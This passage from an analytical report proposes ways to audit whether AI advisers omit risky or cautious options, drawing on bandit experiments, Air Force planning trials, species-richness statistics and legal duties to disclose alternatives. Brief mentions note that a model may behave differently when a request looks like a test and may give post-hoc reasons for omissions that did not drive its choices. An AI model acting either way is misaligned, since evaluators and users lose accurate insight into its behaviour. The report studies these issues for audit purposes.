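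In that version, the choice of planet made no difference. People divided their visits about evenly. The models almost always started with X and then seldom changed planets. At the least random setting, in 90% to 97% of games, they made at least 80% of their visits to a single planet. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9%. In some games almost all visits were to X and in others almost all were to Y, so an average over many games could look balanced.

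Sticking to one planet didn't reduce the amount of gold the models could expect, because the planets were equally good. When one planet had gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models at the same setting found the better one and stayed there for 95% to 98% of visits. Sticking to one choice would do more harm if the better planet changed halfway through, which the experiment did not test. The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first, so an agent that reviews its progress in writing may be more flexible.

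If the study's results carry over to plans, an agent that starts with a bold plan would tend to continue with it after repeated losses, and one that starts with a cautious plan would seldom try anything else. Staged plans would also be less useful, because an agent that almost never switches after a failure would almost always go on to the full commitment even if the trial failed. However, the study did not compare a safe planet with a risky one.

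### Courses of action for military staff

Some planning tools write the options and leave the choice to people. The US Air Force tested several in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Military staff call the options courses of action.

The second experiment, DASH-2, took place in Las Vegas in August, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. The Air Force rated the software's accuracy as similar to people's. It said that in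 one case, one adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%.

Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* cites a speech in which Major General Robert Claude said that the algorithms wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than people, but that not all the plans were viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his measured assessment with the Air Force's enthusiastic press release.

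The results of DASH-3 were better. In the U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, Colonel John Ohlund says that AI systems took under a minute to produce courses of action that accounted for risk, fuel and time. He says 97% of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options were viable. The 97% is for the best system only, so it doesn't show how a typical one performed. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the people.

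These figures measure speed, quantity and validity, but not how much the options differed in risk. Three hundred valid plans could all be small variations on one approach, with different routes or take-off times. If 70% of 300 plans were valid, an officer would also have to find and reject about 90 invalid ones. At 30 seconds a plan, reading all 300 would take two and a half hours, so in practice software would have to choose which few the officer sees.

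That choice is subject to the same errors as an agent's own choice. If all 300 plans were equally good and the software's scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring plan would look almost 3 points better than it was. If some plans were harder to judge, the officer's short list would consist mostly of those.

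## How to measure risk bias in a set of options

To find out whether a list of options leans towards caution or boldness, an auditor needs a list to compare it with and a way to rate risk. Researchers already use most parts of such an audit for other purposes, but apparently nobody has yet combined them into a full audit of risk bias.

### Choosing decisions and building a reference set

The auditor first collects decisions like those people bring to the AI. Fish and colleagues used dilemmas that their participants wrote, plus 26 from public collections of real conversations with chatbots. The requests should be realistic because a model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. Each decision needs enough detail for an expert to judge what the person could do. For the career changer, that includes the household's savings, its fixed costs and nearby courses.

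The reference set should draw on experts, documents and several models, but not on the AI under audit. Career advisers and people who have changed careers could each write a list before seeing anyone else's. Official guides and course catalogues would add options that advisers forget, and models from several companies could add more. The auditor then merges duplicates, removes options this person could not take, and freezes the set before looking at any of the audited AI's answers.

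Earlier studies have compared models' output with a human list. Zhou et al. (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, used experts' reasons for design decisions as the standard and found that models gave more than 60% of them on average. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues measured how closely a model's product ideas matched 200 ideas from students. Neither study rated the risk of the items the models missed.

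Comparing two sources gives a rough estimate of how many options are still missing. Suppose the experts list 12 options and the documents list 10, with 6 in common. The documents contain half of the experts' options. If the two sources are independent, the documents probably contain about half of all the options, so there are about 20. The combined list has 16, which leaves about four missing. If experts and documents tend to omit the same options, more than four are missing.

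### Rating each option's risk

Raters should judge each option without knowing who suggested it or whether the AI listed it. Writing style can reveal the source, so someone should first rewrite all the options in the same style. Fish and colleagues had five models rewrite pairs of replies to 50 dilemmas, to check whether style explained why some models preferred bolder advice than others. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.92. Style may matter more in other tasks, since the models that Choi and colleagues tested strongly preferred alternatives written by GPT-5.

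For investments, the auditor can calculate a standard deviation from past prices. For a career change, raters could estimate the chance that the household loses more than three months' income within two years. They could also judge which of two options is riskier, and the auditor could turn their answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. Pairs are easier to judge, but the scores show only relative risk, not amounts of money.

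An option's risk rating has to reflect the person's circumstances. For example, resigning is much riskier with one month's savings than with two years'. Staying in the job also needs a rating, since the employer may be about to close.

### Running the model and matching its options

The auditor then puts each decision to the AI many times, in separate conversations and in several wordings. "What should I do?", "What are my options?" and "Give me five options" may produce different lists, so the auditor should keep the results for each wording separate. Using one conversation or several can also change the results. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the diversity of GPT-4o's product ideas as one minus their average cosine similarity. It was 0.679 when the model wrote many ideas in one conversation and 0.452 when each idea came from a separate conversation.

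An auditor of option sets should fix the wordings, risk bands and measures before collecting any answers, because someone who chooses them afterwards can find a bias in almost any set of answers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) fixed their main test in advance for *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a study of how the form of a question affects audits for demographic bias. An earlier test with requests for charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models and did not find the same reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

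The auditor should also vary the user's profile, changing one fact at a time, such as savings, dependants or stated attitude to risk. The audit can follow *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), which compares answers to 50 clinical cases in which only the patient's stated or implied identity changes. It finds no racial or sex disparity of the kind documented among human clinicians. Its protocol pairs the random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random draws, so that chance affects both versions of a case in the same way. The protocol also treats each case, not each answer, as the unit of analysis, and requires a separate audit for every configuration in use.

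When Fish and colleagues set models to their lowest reasoning level, the models' survey answers no longer clearly predicted how risky their written advice was. An audit at one reasoning level may therefore not apply to the same model at another.

Next, the auditor matches each listed option to the reference set. "Ask for a transfer" and "move to another department" are the same option, but "retrain" could mean either the evening course or full-time training, so it should count as neither unless the AI specifies which. A missed match looks like an omission, so if the matching process misses one mention in ten, an option on every list will seem to be missing from 10% of them.

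The AI may also list feasible options that are not in the reference set. The raters can judge these too, and the auditor can report the results with and without them.

### Omission rates, span and tilt

Suppose the reference set is the five options from A, the safest, to E, the riskiest, with standard deviations of $0, $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 and $20,000. The auditor puts A and B in the low-risk band, C in the middle band, and D and E in the high-risk band. In 60 runs, an AI lists A, B and C 36 times, A, B and D 12 times, and B, C and D 12 times. A band is missing from a run when the AI lists none of that band's options.

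| Measure | Result | With the full reference set |
|---|---|---|
| Omission rate of A, B, C, D and E | 20%, 0%, 20%, 60%, 100% | 0% for each |
| Omission rate of the low, middle and high bands | 0%, 20%, 60% | 0% for each |
| Average span from safest to riskiest | 11 | 20 |
| Average tilt | −3.7 | 0 |

The omission rates show which options the lists tend to leave out, and the tilt shows which way the lists lean. But an average tilt can hide large differences between lists. If half the lists contained only A and B and the other half only D and E, the average tilt would be zero, but every user would see a list with a tilt of −7.5 or +7.5. The auditor should therefore report both the average tilt and how much it varies from run to run.

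The audit should also record how often the AI lists doing nothing, waiting, and a reversible trial as options. An option should count as waiting only if it names a date or event that reopens the decision, since otherwise it is the same as doing nothing. It should count as a trial only if it has a limit on its cost and a result that would lead the person to stop. An AI that often says "test the waters" but never explains how would then score poorly on trials.

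The parts of the audit differ in how well established they are.

| Part of the audit | Status |
|---|---|
| Repeating requests in several wordings | Established |
| Changing one fact in a user's profile | Established in audits for demographic bias |
| Comparing a model's list with a human one | Established for design reasons and product ideas, new for risky courses of action |
| Comparing risk in pairs | Established for whole replies, new for single options |
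| Omission rate of one item | Established for brands |
| Omission rate by risk band, span and tilt | Proposal |
| Recording inaction, waiting and trials | Proposal |

### Separating the list from the ranking

The audit so far describes the list. The auditor can vary both the list and the AI's ranking of it to find out how much each contributes to the AI's caution. Testing every combination of two factors is a standard experimental design, but applying it to option sets is a proposal.

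Suppose the user's λ is 0.04, but the AI ranks options with a λ of 0.06 and lists only A, B and C. The table shows which option comes first in each combination, with its standard deviation in thousands of dollars.

| List | Ranked with the user's λ of 0.04 | Ranked with the model's λ of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| All five options | D, 15 | C, 10 |
| Only A, B and C | C, 10 | C, 10 |

The AI has both faults and recommends C. If its developers correct only the ranking, it still recommends C, because D is not on the list. If they correct only the list, the recommendation stays the same, because at a λ of 0.06 C scores 5 and D scores 4.25. Someone who corrected one fault at a time would conclude that neither mattered, while someone who introduced one fault at a time into a sound adviser would blame each for the whole difference of $5,000. Only the four results together show that both faults need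 correcting.

The same ranking error can matter much more with a different list. If the AI lists only A and E, then E, with a standard deviation of 20, ranks first under the user's λ, while A, with a standard deviation of zero, ranks first under the model's. The error then changes the standard deviation of the top-ranked option by 20, compared with 5 when all the options are listed.

To run the test on a real AI, the auditor needs the AI's own list and the reference set. The AI ranks each list in a new conversation, and the auditor also ranks each list by the user's attitude to risk. That attitude is hard to measure because people's answers to questions about it change, so the auditor may prefer to let the user choose from both lists. The auditor should change the order of the options between runs. Choi and colleagues shuffled theirs, used five wordings of the question and took the most common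 answer.

An AI can't be relied on to notice when the correct option is missing from its list. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tests models on 70 diagnostic cases, each with a list of possible diagnoses. In 18 cases, the list omitted the correct diagnosis. When "None of the above" was also an option, GPT-6 Luna chose it in only 4 of those 18 cases. Another model, Laya, chose it in 9, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where the correct diagnosis was available. High confidence doesn't show that the list is complete either, because some of the models divide their probability among the options supplied, so a wrong answer can receive most of it by being the least implausible.

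### How many runs are enough

In the invented audit, E was missing from all 60 lists. That does not prove the AI would never list it. If each run has a chance p of including an option, the chance that n runs all omit it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Runs without the option | 95% upper bound on its chance of appearing |
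|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Fish and colleagues needed only three replies per dilemma because they averaged over all their dilemmas. For a single dilemma, an option missing from all three replies might still appear in most replies if more were collected. Even 60 runs can mislead an auditor who checks many options. If an AI lists each of 20 options in 5% of runs, about one will be missing from all 60 runs by chance. The bound also applies only to the wordings and profiles tested.

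A more precise estimate for one decision says little about others. Suppose the AI's true tilt varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 5, and the tilt of individual lists varies around that with another standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average tilt is then

√(25 / decisions + 25 / total runs)

With 600 runs, testing 60 decisions 10 times each gives a standard error of 0.7, compared with 1.6 for testing 10 decisions 60 times each. Testing more decisions is better for finding out whether the AI leans towards caution in general, while repeating each decision more often is better for finding out which options it omits from a particular decision.

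*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* also recommends reporting a noise floor and a minimum detectable effect. The noise floor is the difference that appears by chance, which an auditor can measure by comparing two batches of identical requests. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest real difference that the audit would probably find. For the usual 5% significance test and an 80% chance of detection, it is about 2.8 standard errors, which is a tilt of 4.5 under the first plan and 1.9 under the second. If the first plan finds no significant tilt, the AI could still have a true tilt of −3.

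### Estimating the options a model has not yet listed

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. A few days of trapping catch the common butterflies, and the number of species caught only once or twice suggests how many remain uncaught. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, compare many methods for this. One of the simplest is the Chao1 estimate:

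estimated total = number seen + f₁² / (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose an AI's answers to the career changer contain 12 distinct options, of which 4 appear once and 2 appear twice. The estimate is 12 + 16/4 = 16, which suggests the AI would eventually list about four more options.

The formula comes from assuming that every option appears at random at the same average rate r, so that the counts have a Poisson distribution. The number of options seen once, divided by the number never seen, should then be about r, and the number seen twice divided by the number seen once should be about r/2. The first ratio is therefore twice the second, which gives f₁²/(2 × f₂) for the number never seen. In reality some options are much rarer than others, so the result is better treated as a lower bound. Schmitz and Rahmann found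 that simple estimates of this kind tend to be too low when samples are small and some species are much more common than others.

A variant called Chao2 fits lists of options better, because it counts how many lists include each option, and a list normally mentions an option only once. *Inventory statistics meet big data* (Khalighifar, Jiménez and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula, which multiplies the added term by (T − 1)/T, where T is the number of lists. With 60 lists, the estimate is 15.9 instead of 16. *STADS* (2018), which applies these methods to software testing, also uses Chao2 where a single trial can reveal several species.

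The same counts show whether more runs are worthwhile. By the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next option listed is new is about f₁ divided by the number of options listed so far, including repeats. If the 60 lists have five options each, that is 4/300, or about one new option in every 15 lists.

These estimates are sensitive to matching errors, because a misread option usually looks like a rare one. If the auditor wrongly counts one unusual paraphrase as a separate option, the count becomes 13 options, 5 of them seen once, and the estimate rises from 16 to about 19. Khalighifar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating 100 real species and 10 false ones that were about a million times rarer. The estimates settled on the correct number after around 150 days of observation, but rose after several hundred days as the false species began to appear. More runs therefore help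 only if the matching is accurate.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied a related method to language models. They collect answers, discard invalid ones, group those with the same meaning, count how often each group appears, and extrapolate to estimate the total number of groups. They asked each model 1,000 times to invent a job it would find appealing if it could dream. ChatGPT-4o gave 409 distinct answers, with an estimated total of 1,680, and DeepSeek-V3 gave 7, with an estimated total of 10. When they asked models for mathematical theorems, clearer instructions and requests for more answers at a time raised both the observed and the estimated totals, so an estimate describes a model under a particular kind of request.

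Chao1 and similar methods estimate how many options the model could list, which may differ from how many the person could take. If an AI lists A, B and C in all 60 runs, no option appears only once, so the added term is zero and the estimated total is three, even though the feasible set has five. The estimate can also be too high, because it counts training grants that the AI suggests but the user cannot get. Identifying which feasible options are missing requires the reference set.

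### Why diversity measures miss risk

The most common measure of variety in studies of idea generation is the average distance between every pair of ideas, where distance is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) adds four others: the average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour, the average distance from each idea to the most central one, the average link length in a minimum spanning tree (the shortest network that connects all the ideas), and how evenly the ideas spread over groups with similar meanings.

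These measures have problems even for their intended purpose. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) favors sorting ideas into categories, because embeddings can confuse wording with meaning and give results that depend on the program used to produce them. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rephrase all the ideas in their study, 80% to 90% of the gap in diversity between people's ideas and GPT-4's remained, so wording explained only a small part of it.

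Even if the distances measured risk perfectly, so that the distance between two options was the difference between their standard deviations, the measures would not show whether a list leans toward safer or riskier options.

| Measure | A, B, C | C, D, E | A, C, E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between pairs | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Average distance to nearest neighbour | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Average distance to the most central option | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
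| Average link in the spanning tree | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Average distance from the five reference options to the nearest listed one | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Tilt | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the option taken at λ = 0.04 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The cautious list and the bold list have the same diversity on every measure. They also cover the reference set equally well, because missing the two riskiest options counts the same as missing the two safest. The third list is the most diverse and has no tilt, but it omits D, so the person still takes C. Omission rates for individual options would show that D is missing.

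Other measures of variety capture some of what embeddings miss. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) describes logical diversity, which a model assesses by examining the propositions or opinions that texts express. Such a measure could distinguish "resign" from "don't resign", which embeddings may place close together, but it would not measure how much the person could lose by doing either. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) measures diversity both across all the ideas on a topic and within smaller groups of them. Measuring variety both across lists and within each list would help here, because a user usually sees only one list and gains nothing from variety across other people's lists.

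A set of options can become less diverse as the options become bolder. Terwiesch and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each of 100 product ideas bolder, and then bolder again. The resulting ideas had a diversity score of 0.575, well below the 0.679 of the model's ordinary ideas, although the researchers had expected more variety. Many of the ideas had gained the same features, particularly scents. The result shows that variety is a poor guide to boldness, but not that the bolder ideas carried more risk, because nobody rated how risky the products were.

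### A biased reference set

The tilt depends as much on the reference set as on the AI. The list A, B and C has a tilt of −5 against all five options. If the experts also overlooked D and E, the tilt would be zero and the AI would seem unbiased. If they added two bolder options with standard deviations of 25 and 30, the tilt would be −10. Splitting E into three versions with the same risk would also change the tilt, from −5 to −7.9, without adding any new kind of action. Splitting affects omission rates by band less, because a band counts as present if any of its options appears.

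Adding more models may not remove a bias. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that models from different companies produce similar ideas, mostly digital and technological ones. Terwiesch and colleagues found that a pool of ideas from four companies' models was almost as diverse as the students' ideas (0.763 against 0.773), but a diverse pool can still have gaps. When they enlarged GPT-4o's pool from 100 ideas to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance was still 0.711, down from 0.762.

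Human lists can be one-sided too. Career advisers may see mostly people whose plans went wrong, and training colleges have an incentive to recommend their own courses. The auditor can recalculate the tilt three times, leaving out the experts, the documents and the models in turn. If the tilt changes sign in any of these recalculations, the auditor cannot conclude which way the AI leans.

### Disputed ratings and biased judges

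Raters can reasonably disagree about risk, because one may think mainly of lost income and another of the strain on a marriage. If raters put E's standard deviation at 10 instead of 20, the average of the reference set falls from 10 to 8 and the tilt of A, B and C shrinks from −5 to −3. The tilt is still negative, but E moves to the middle band, which changes the omission rates. Reporting the results separately for each rater shows which conclusions depend on the choice of rater.

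Models can rate far more options than people can, but their ratings need checking. Fish and colleagues showed their judge model each pair of replies 20 times, reversing the order half the time, and took the median verdict. The judge agreed with people 66% of the time. Counting a tie as a match for either answer raised agreement to 92%, but chance alone would then have produced 88%. An auditor who reported only the 92% would make the judge look much better than it is.

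Agreement between several judge models doesn't show that their risk ratings are accurate either, because the models may share a bias, as their common preference for GPT-5's alternatives suggests. If judges rate familiar suggestions as safer than they are, the AI's own list will look too safe and unusual options too risky. People should therefore rate a random sample of options from every risk band. The auditor should compare their ratings with the judges' separately for familiar and unusual options, because an overall comparison could hide opposite errors in the two groups.

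Auditors can also test their method by planting errors of known size in the data. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with disparities and confirmed that their method recovered them. A risk auditor could take complete lists, delete the riskiest option from 20% of them, and check whether the audit reports an omission rate of about 20%. Passing this test would show that the matching and counting work, but not that the risk ratings are right, since the auditor used those ratings to choose which option to delete.

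### Good reasons to leave an option out

Leaving out an option can be reasonable. The user may have ruled it out, or it may be illegal or worse than another option in every respect. A short answer also has to leave something out, and the omitted options may be weaker on average. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the students' product ideas furthest from anything GPT-4 had proposed attracted less interest from potential buyers on average. An unusual option can still be the best one for a particular person.

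The auditor can identify justified omissions by asking experts, before they see any results, which options a competent adviser should mention to this user. Legal tests for what counts as a reasonable alternative may help the experts decide. The audit can then report separate omission rates for the options that should be mentioned and for the rest.

Changing the user's circumstances provides further evidence. If an AI omits full-time training in 90% of runs for users with one month's savings but in 20% of runs for those with two years' savings, it is probably responding to what each user can afford to lose. If it omits the option in 80% of runs for both, the user's savings do not explain the omissions. Asking for a longer list can also help. If an option appears when the AI gives ten suggestions but not when it gives three, the AI can generate it but ranks it low.

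The AI's own explanation is weaker evidence. When asked why it left out full-time training, the AI may give a sensible reason that had no influence on the original list. The auditor can test that reason by changing the fact behind it. If the AI says the user had too little money, full-time training should appear on the list when the auditor repeats the request with more savings.

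## What an option set should contain and how to widen it

An audit can show which options an AI leaves out, but someone still has to decide which ones it should list. Most answers have room for only a few options, and any selection will suit some people better than others.

In the five-option example, each option is best for somebody. The table lists one such person for each option, from very cautious (λ = 0.3) to bold (λ = 0.01), and shows how much each person loses, in certainty equivalents, if they see only three options.

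| List | λ = 0.3 (A is best) | λ = 0.12 (B is best) | λ = 0.06 (C is best) | λ = 0.04 (D is best) | λ = 0.01 (E is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | $500 | $3,500 |
| C, D, E | $9,000 | $1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, E | 0 | $1,500 | 0 | $500 | 0 |
| B, C, E | $750 | 0 | 0 | $500 | 0 |

A list of three can't include the best option for each of these five people, so any list that short leaves someone worse off. The five lose less in total from the list B, C, E, which tilts slightly towards risk, than from A, C, E, which has no tilt, so aiming for zero tilt doesn't solve the problem. The most cautious person has the largest loss in the table, which occurs when the safe options are missing. In practice, that person can often think of the safest option without help, since it may be the job they already have.

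### Whose attitude to risk the list should reflect

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask whose attitude to risk should guide an AI agent that acts for someone. They discuss how an agent chooses, not which options it lists, but most of their arguments also apply to listing options.

One position is that an AI should match its list to the user's attitude to risk, because the user has to live with the outcome and may care about the risk itself as well as the result. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious client whose financial adviser secretly makes an extreme bet with their retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if they avoided risk only to protect their money, but if they also dislike having their savings put at risk, the adviser has taken something from them even though they are richer. Matching also makes good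 use of a short list. An AI that knew a user's λ was 0.04 could list only B, C and D without leaving that user worse off.

It is hard to find out what a person's attitude to risk is. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that people's general descriptions of themselves and their past behaviour are better evidence than their choices between lotteries, but that even the best available evidence is coarse. Many people also change their answers, as the survey repeated in 2007 and 2009 showed. And a person can have conflicting attitudes. For example, someone who picks the safest investment every year may end up with too little at retirement, which they also wanted to avoid.

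If an AI matches its list to a user's caution, that caution can also count twice, once when the AI picks the options and again when the user chooses among them. Suppose a user with a λ of 0.06 says they are cautious, and the AI lists A, B and C. C suits them best, but if they judge risk by comparing the listed options, they may choose B because C looks risky next to the others.

The second position is to show the full range and let the user choose. This avoids having to measure the user's attitude to risk, and people may discover from the list that they want more or less risk than they thought. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite three model portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. The conservative one holds 30% in shares, and its worst loss in the published figures is 14.0%. The moderate one holds 60% and lost up to 32.3%, and the aggressive one holds 80% and lost up to 44.4%. Even clients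 who know little about investing can see how much they might lose with each.

Someone still has to decide where the range ends. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that Schwab's experts offer no portfolio made up entirely of shares or entirely of bonds. None of the three portfolios they do offer suits a client who can't afford to lose 14%. Because the range of a list affects what people choose, putting the portfolio with 60% in shares in the middle may also draw clients towards it.

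A third position is that the AI should leave out options likely to cause serious harm, whatever the user's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it would be unacceptable for a self-driving car to copy drivers who like to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit. They also cite the philosopher Lara Buchak's argument that anyone deciding for several people, or for a person whose attitude is unknown, should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. A chatbot often knows little about its users, and a decision like the career changer's also puts a spouse's money at risk.

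But Buchak's argument is about decisions made for other people, and an adviser who mentions an option leaves the decision to the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues say that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but doesn't have to help. Mentioning an option falls somewhere between stopping someone and helping them. Leaving an option out is also paternalistic, because it limits people's choices without asking them. It can even increase the harm if the user goes ahead without knowing a safer way, as with the medicine that is dangerous to stop abruptly.

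The three positions conflict less if each applies to a different step. The AI can aim for a wide range when it generates options, use the user's attitude to risk when it ranks them, and openly exclude an option if the likely harm is serious enough. If the AI misjudges that attitude, the mistake affects only the ranking, which the user can see and dispute.

Offering a wider set of options works less well when an AI agent acts alone, because the user may never see a list. The agent still has to act on some attitude to risk, and it would be wise to ask the user before doing anything that could cause a large or irreversible loss. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that matching users to a few ready-made classes of risk attitude may work better than trying to learn each person's attitude precisely.

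### What the law already requires of human advisers

Courts and regulators have had to decide which alternatives a professional may leave out. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled in the case of Nadine Montgomery, a woman with diabetes whose baby was severely injured during birth. Diabetic mothers face a risk of about 9–10% that the baby's shoulders will get stuck. Her obstetrician hadn't told her this, partly because she thought women who knew would ask for a caesarean, which she didn't believe was in their interest.

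The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of any reasonable alternative treatments. As the Modern Law Review article *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024) explains, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. A doctor therefore can't leave out a reasonable treatment on the grounds that the patient might choose it. But the court did not specify which alternatives are reasonable.

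The UK Supreme Court ruled on which treatments a doctor must discuss with a patient in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). A cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a man admitted twice with chest pains, because she judged them inappropriate. He later died, and his family argued that she should have told him about them. The court unanimously ruled against the family. It held that the doctor judges which treatments are reasonable alternatives, provided that a responsible body of medical opinion supports the judgment and that opinion stands up to logic.

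In the judges' example, a condition has ten possible treatments, and the doctor, with that kind of professional support, considers four of them reasonable. The doctor must tell the patient about all four, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable too, but may leave out the other six. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a summary by barristers, stresses that doctors can't mention only the treatments they prefer. Benyounes (2023) distinguishes "reasonable" options from merely "possible" ones.

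So the patient's point of view helps determine which risks matter, while the profession decides which treatments are worth mentioning. This spares doctors from reciting every conceivable treatment, but a patient can't argue for one of the other six if they have never heard of it. The test is also hard to apply to AI advice about changing careers, since no profession has an agreed view of which career moves are reasonable. The experts who compile a reference set could perhaps take the profession's place.

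US brokers must consider alternatives to what they recommend, but they don't have to discuss them with the client. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, say in *Standards of Conduct for Broker-Dealers and Investment Advisers Care Obligations* that a broker should consider reasonably available alternatives early, rather than after deciding what to recommend. The search should start with a broad set of investments and narrow it to fit the client. Comparing only different share classes of the same fund would probably not be enough.

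The bulletin also covers firms that sell only a few products, a problem much like an AI's short list. One product may suit the client better than the rest and still be unsuitable, and the staff say the firm shouldn't recommend any of them in that case. A broker who wants to recommend something risky should ask whether a safer product would achieve the same aim, but doesn't have to examine every product the firm can obtain. The bulletin gives the staff's views and has no legal force, but the SEC has penalized investment advisers for failing to consider cheaper money market funds that were available to them.

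In the EU, advisers who call themselves independent must meet a stricter standard. *Authorisation and Operating Conditions for Investment Firms*, part of the MiFID II directive, requires them to assess a sufficient range of products, diverse in type and issuer. Every firm that gives investment advice must also tell clients whether it considered a broad or restricted range. The directive doesn't mention diversity of risk, although the range must be wide enough to meet the client's objectives. An adviser could compare shares, funds and bonds from dozens of issuers without including any that carry the level of risk that suits a particular client.

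The EU came close to changing its rules on advice in 2026. According to Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy* (2026), the package would have required advisers to consider a client's need for diversification where possible. It would also have allowed a lighter check of the client's circumstances when an adviser recommended only cheap, simple and well-diversified products. Parliament still had to confirm the agreement, which was widely seen as a formality. But in November, it voted against new rules for small investors, apparently this package. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU-Parlament stimmt gegen neue Schutzregeln für Kleinanleger* (2026) reports that members thought the rules brought too much bureaucracy and too little protection. Advisers' existing duty to assess a sufficient range of products did not depend on that vote.

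Doing nothing is the option people most easily forget to evaluate, and US environmental law calls for evaluating it. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. In 2025 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the general regulations that told agencies to include a no-action alternative. But the Act, as amended in 2023, still calls for a reasonable range of feasible alternatives and an analysis of any environmental harm from taking no action. An AI could treat inaction the same way, by listing "stay in your job" with its own risks instead of assuming it is safe.

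The four duties differ in what the adviser has to do with the alternatives.

| Duty | Which alternatives count | Whether the person affected learns about them |
|---|---|---|
| UK informed consent | Treatments the doctor reasonably considers suitable, with professional support | Yes |
| US brokers' duty of care | Reasonably available products that fit the client | Not necessarily |
| EU independent investment advice | A sufficient range, diverse in type and issuer | Only whether the range was broad or restricted |
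| US environmental review | Feasible ways to meet the project's purpose, and no action | Yes, in a public document |

No court or regulator appears to have ruled that an AI system must itself mention reasonable alternatives. Regulators have mostly addressed professionals who use AI. In 2024 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, reminded investment firms that their duties to clients still apply when they use it. Troutman's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* says that US advisers' obligations are so far unchanged. A broker who passes on a chatbot's three suggestions would therefore still have to consider what the chatbot left out.

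The protections for someone who asks the chatbot directly are less clear. Vigilant's *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management* (2026) reports that Brian Daly, who runs the SEC's investment management division, called it an open question whether AI tools could count as investment advice or need to register. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that by October the division's director was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI.

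### Asking for objectives before options

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argued in *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) that people should work out what they want to achieve before they look for ways to achieve it. People who start with the obvious alternatives tend to compare only those, but they can use an objective to search for others.

Suppose the career changer wants to work in the new field within two years, keep paying the mortgage, and avoid using the spouse's savings. An AI can list options for each objective in turn. Part-time study or an employer that pays trainees could help cover the mortgage, and a grant could spare the spouse's savings. The AI can then look for options that serve several objectives at once, such as a paid apprenticeship. It would be less likely to find that option if it started from the question "Should I resign or stay?"

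People need help with this step because they overlook many of their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked participants to write down what mattered to them in a decision and later showed them a longer list. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they recognized as relevant, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as the ones they had written. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people thought of more and better alternatives when they used their objectives as prompts.

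Both studies are good evidence that the method helps people, but neither tested AI advice or measured how risky the alternatives were. Asking "What do you want to protect?" will probably produce safer options than asking "What do you hope to achieve?", so an AI should ask both. It should also suggest objectives the user may have missed and let the user reject them.

SEC staff recommend a similar order for investments. If a client wants exposure to a particular industry, the firm should first compare the types of product that would provide it, rather than pick one product and then look for others like it.

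### Requiring an option in each risk band

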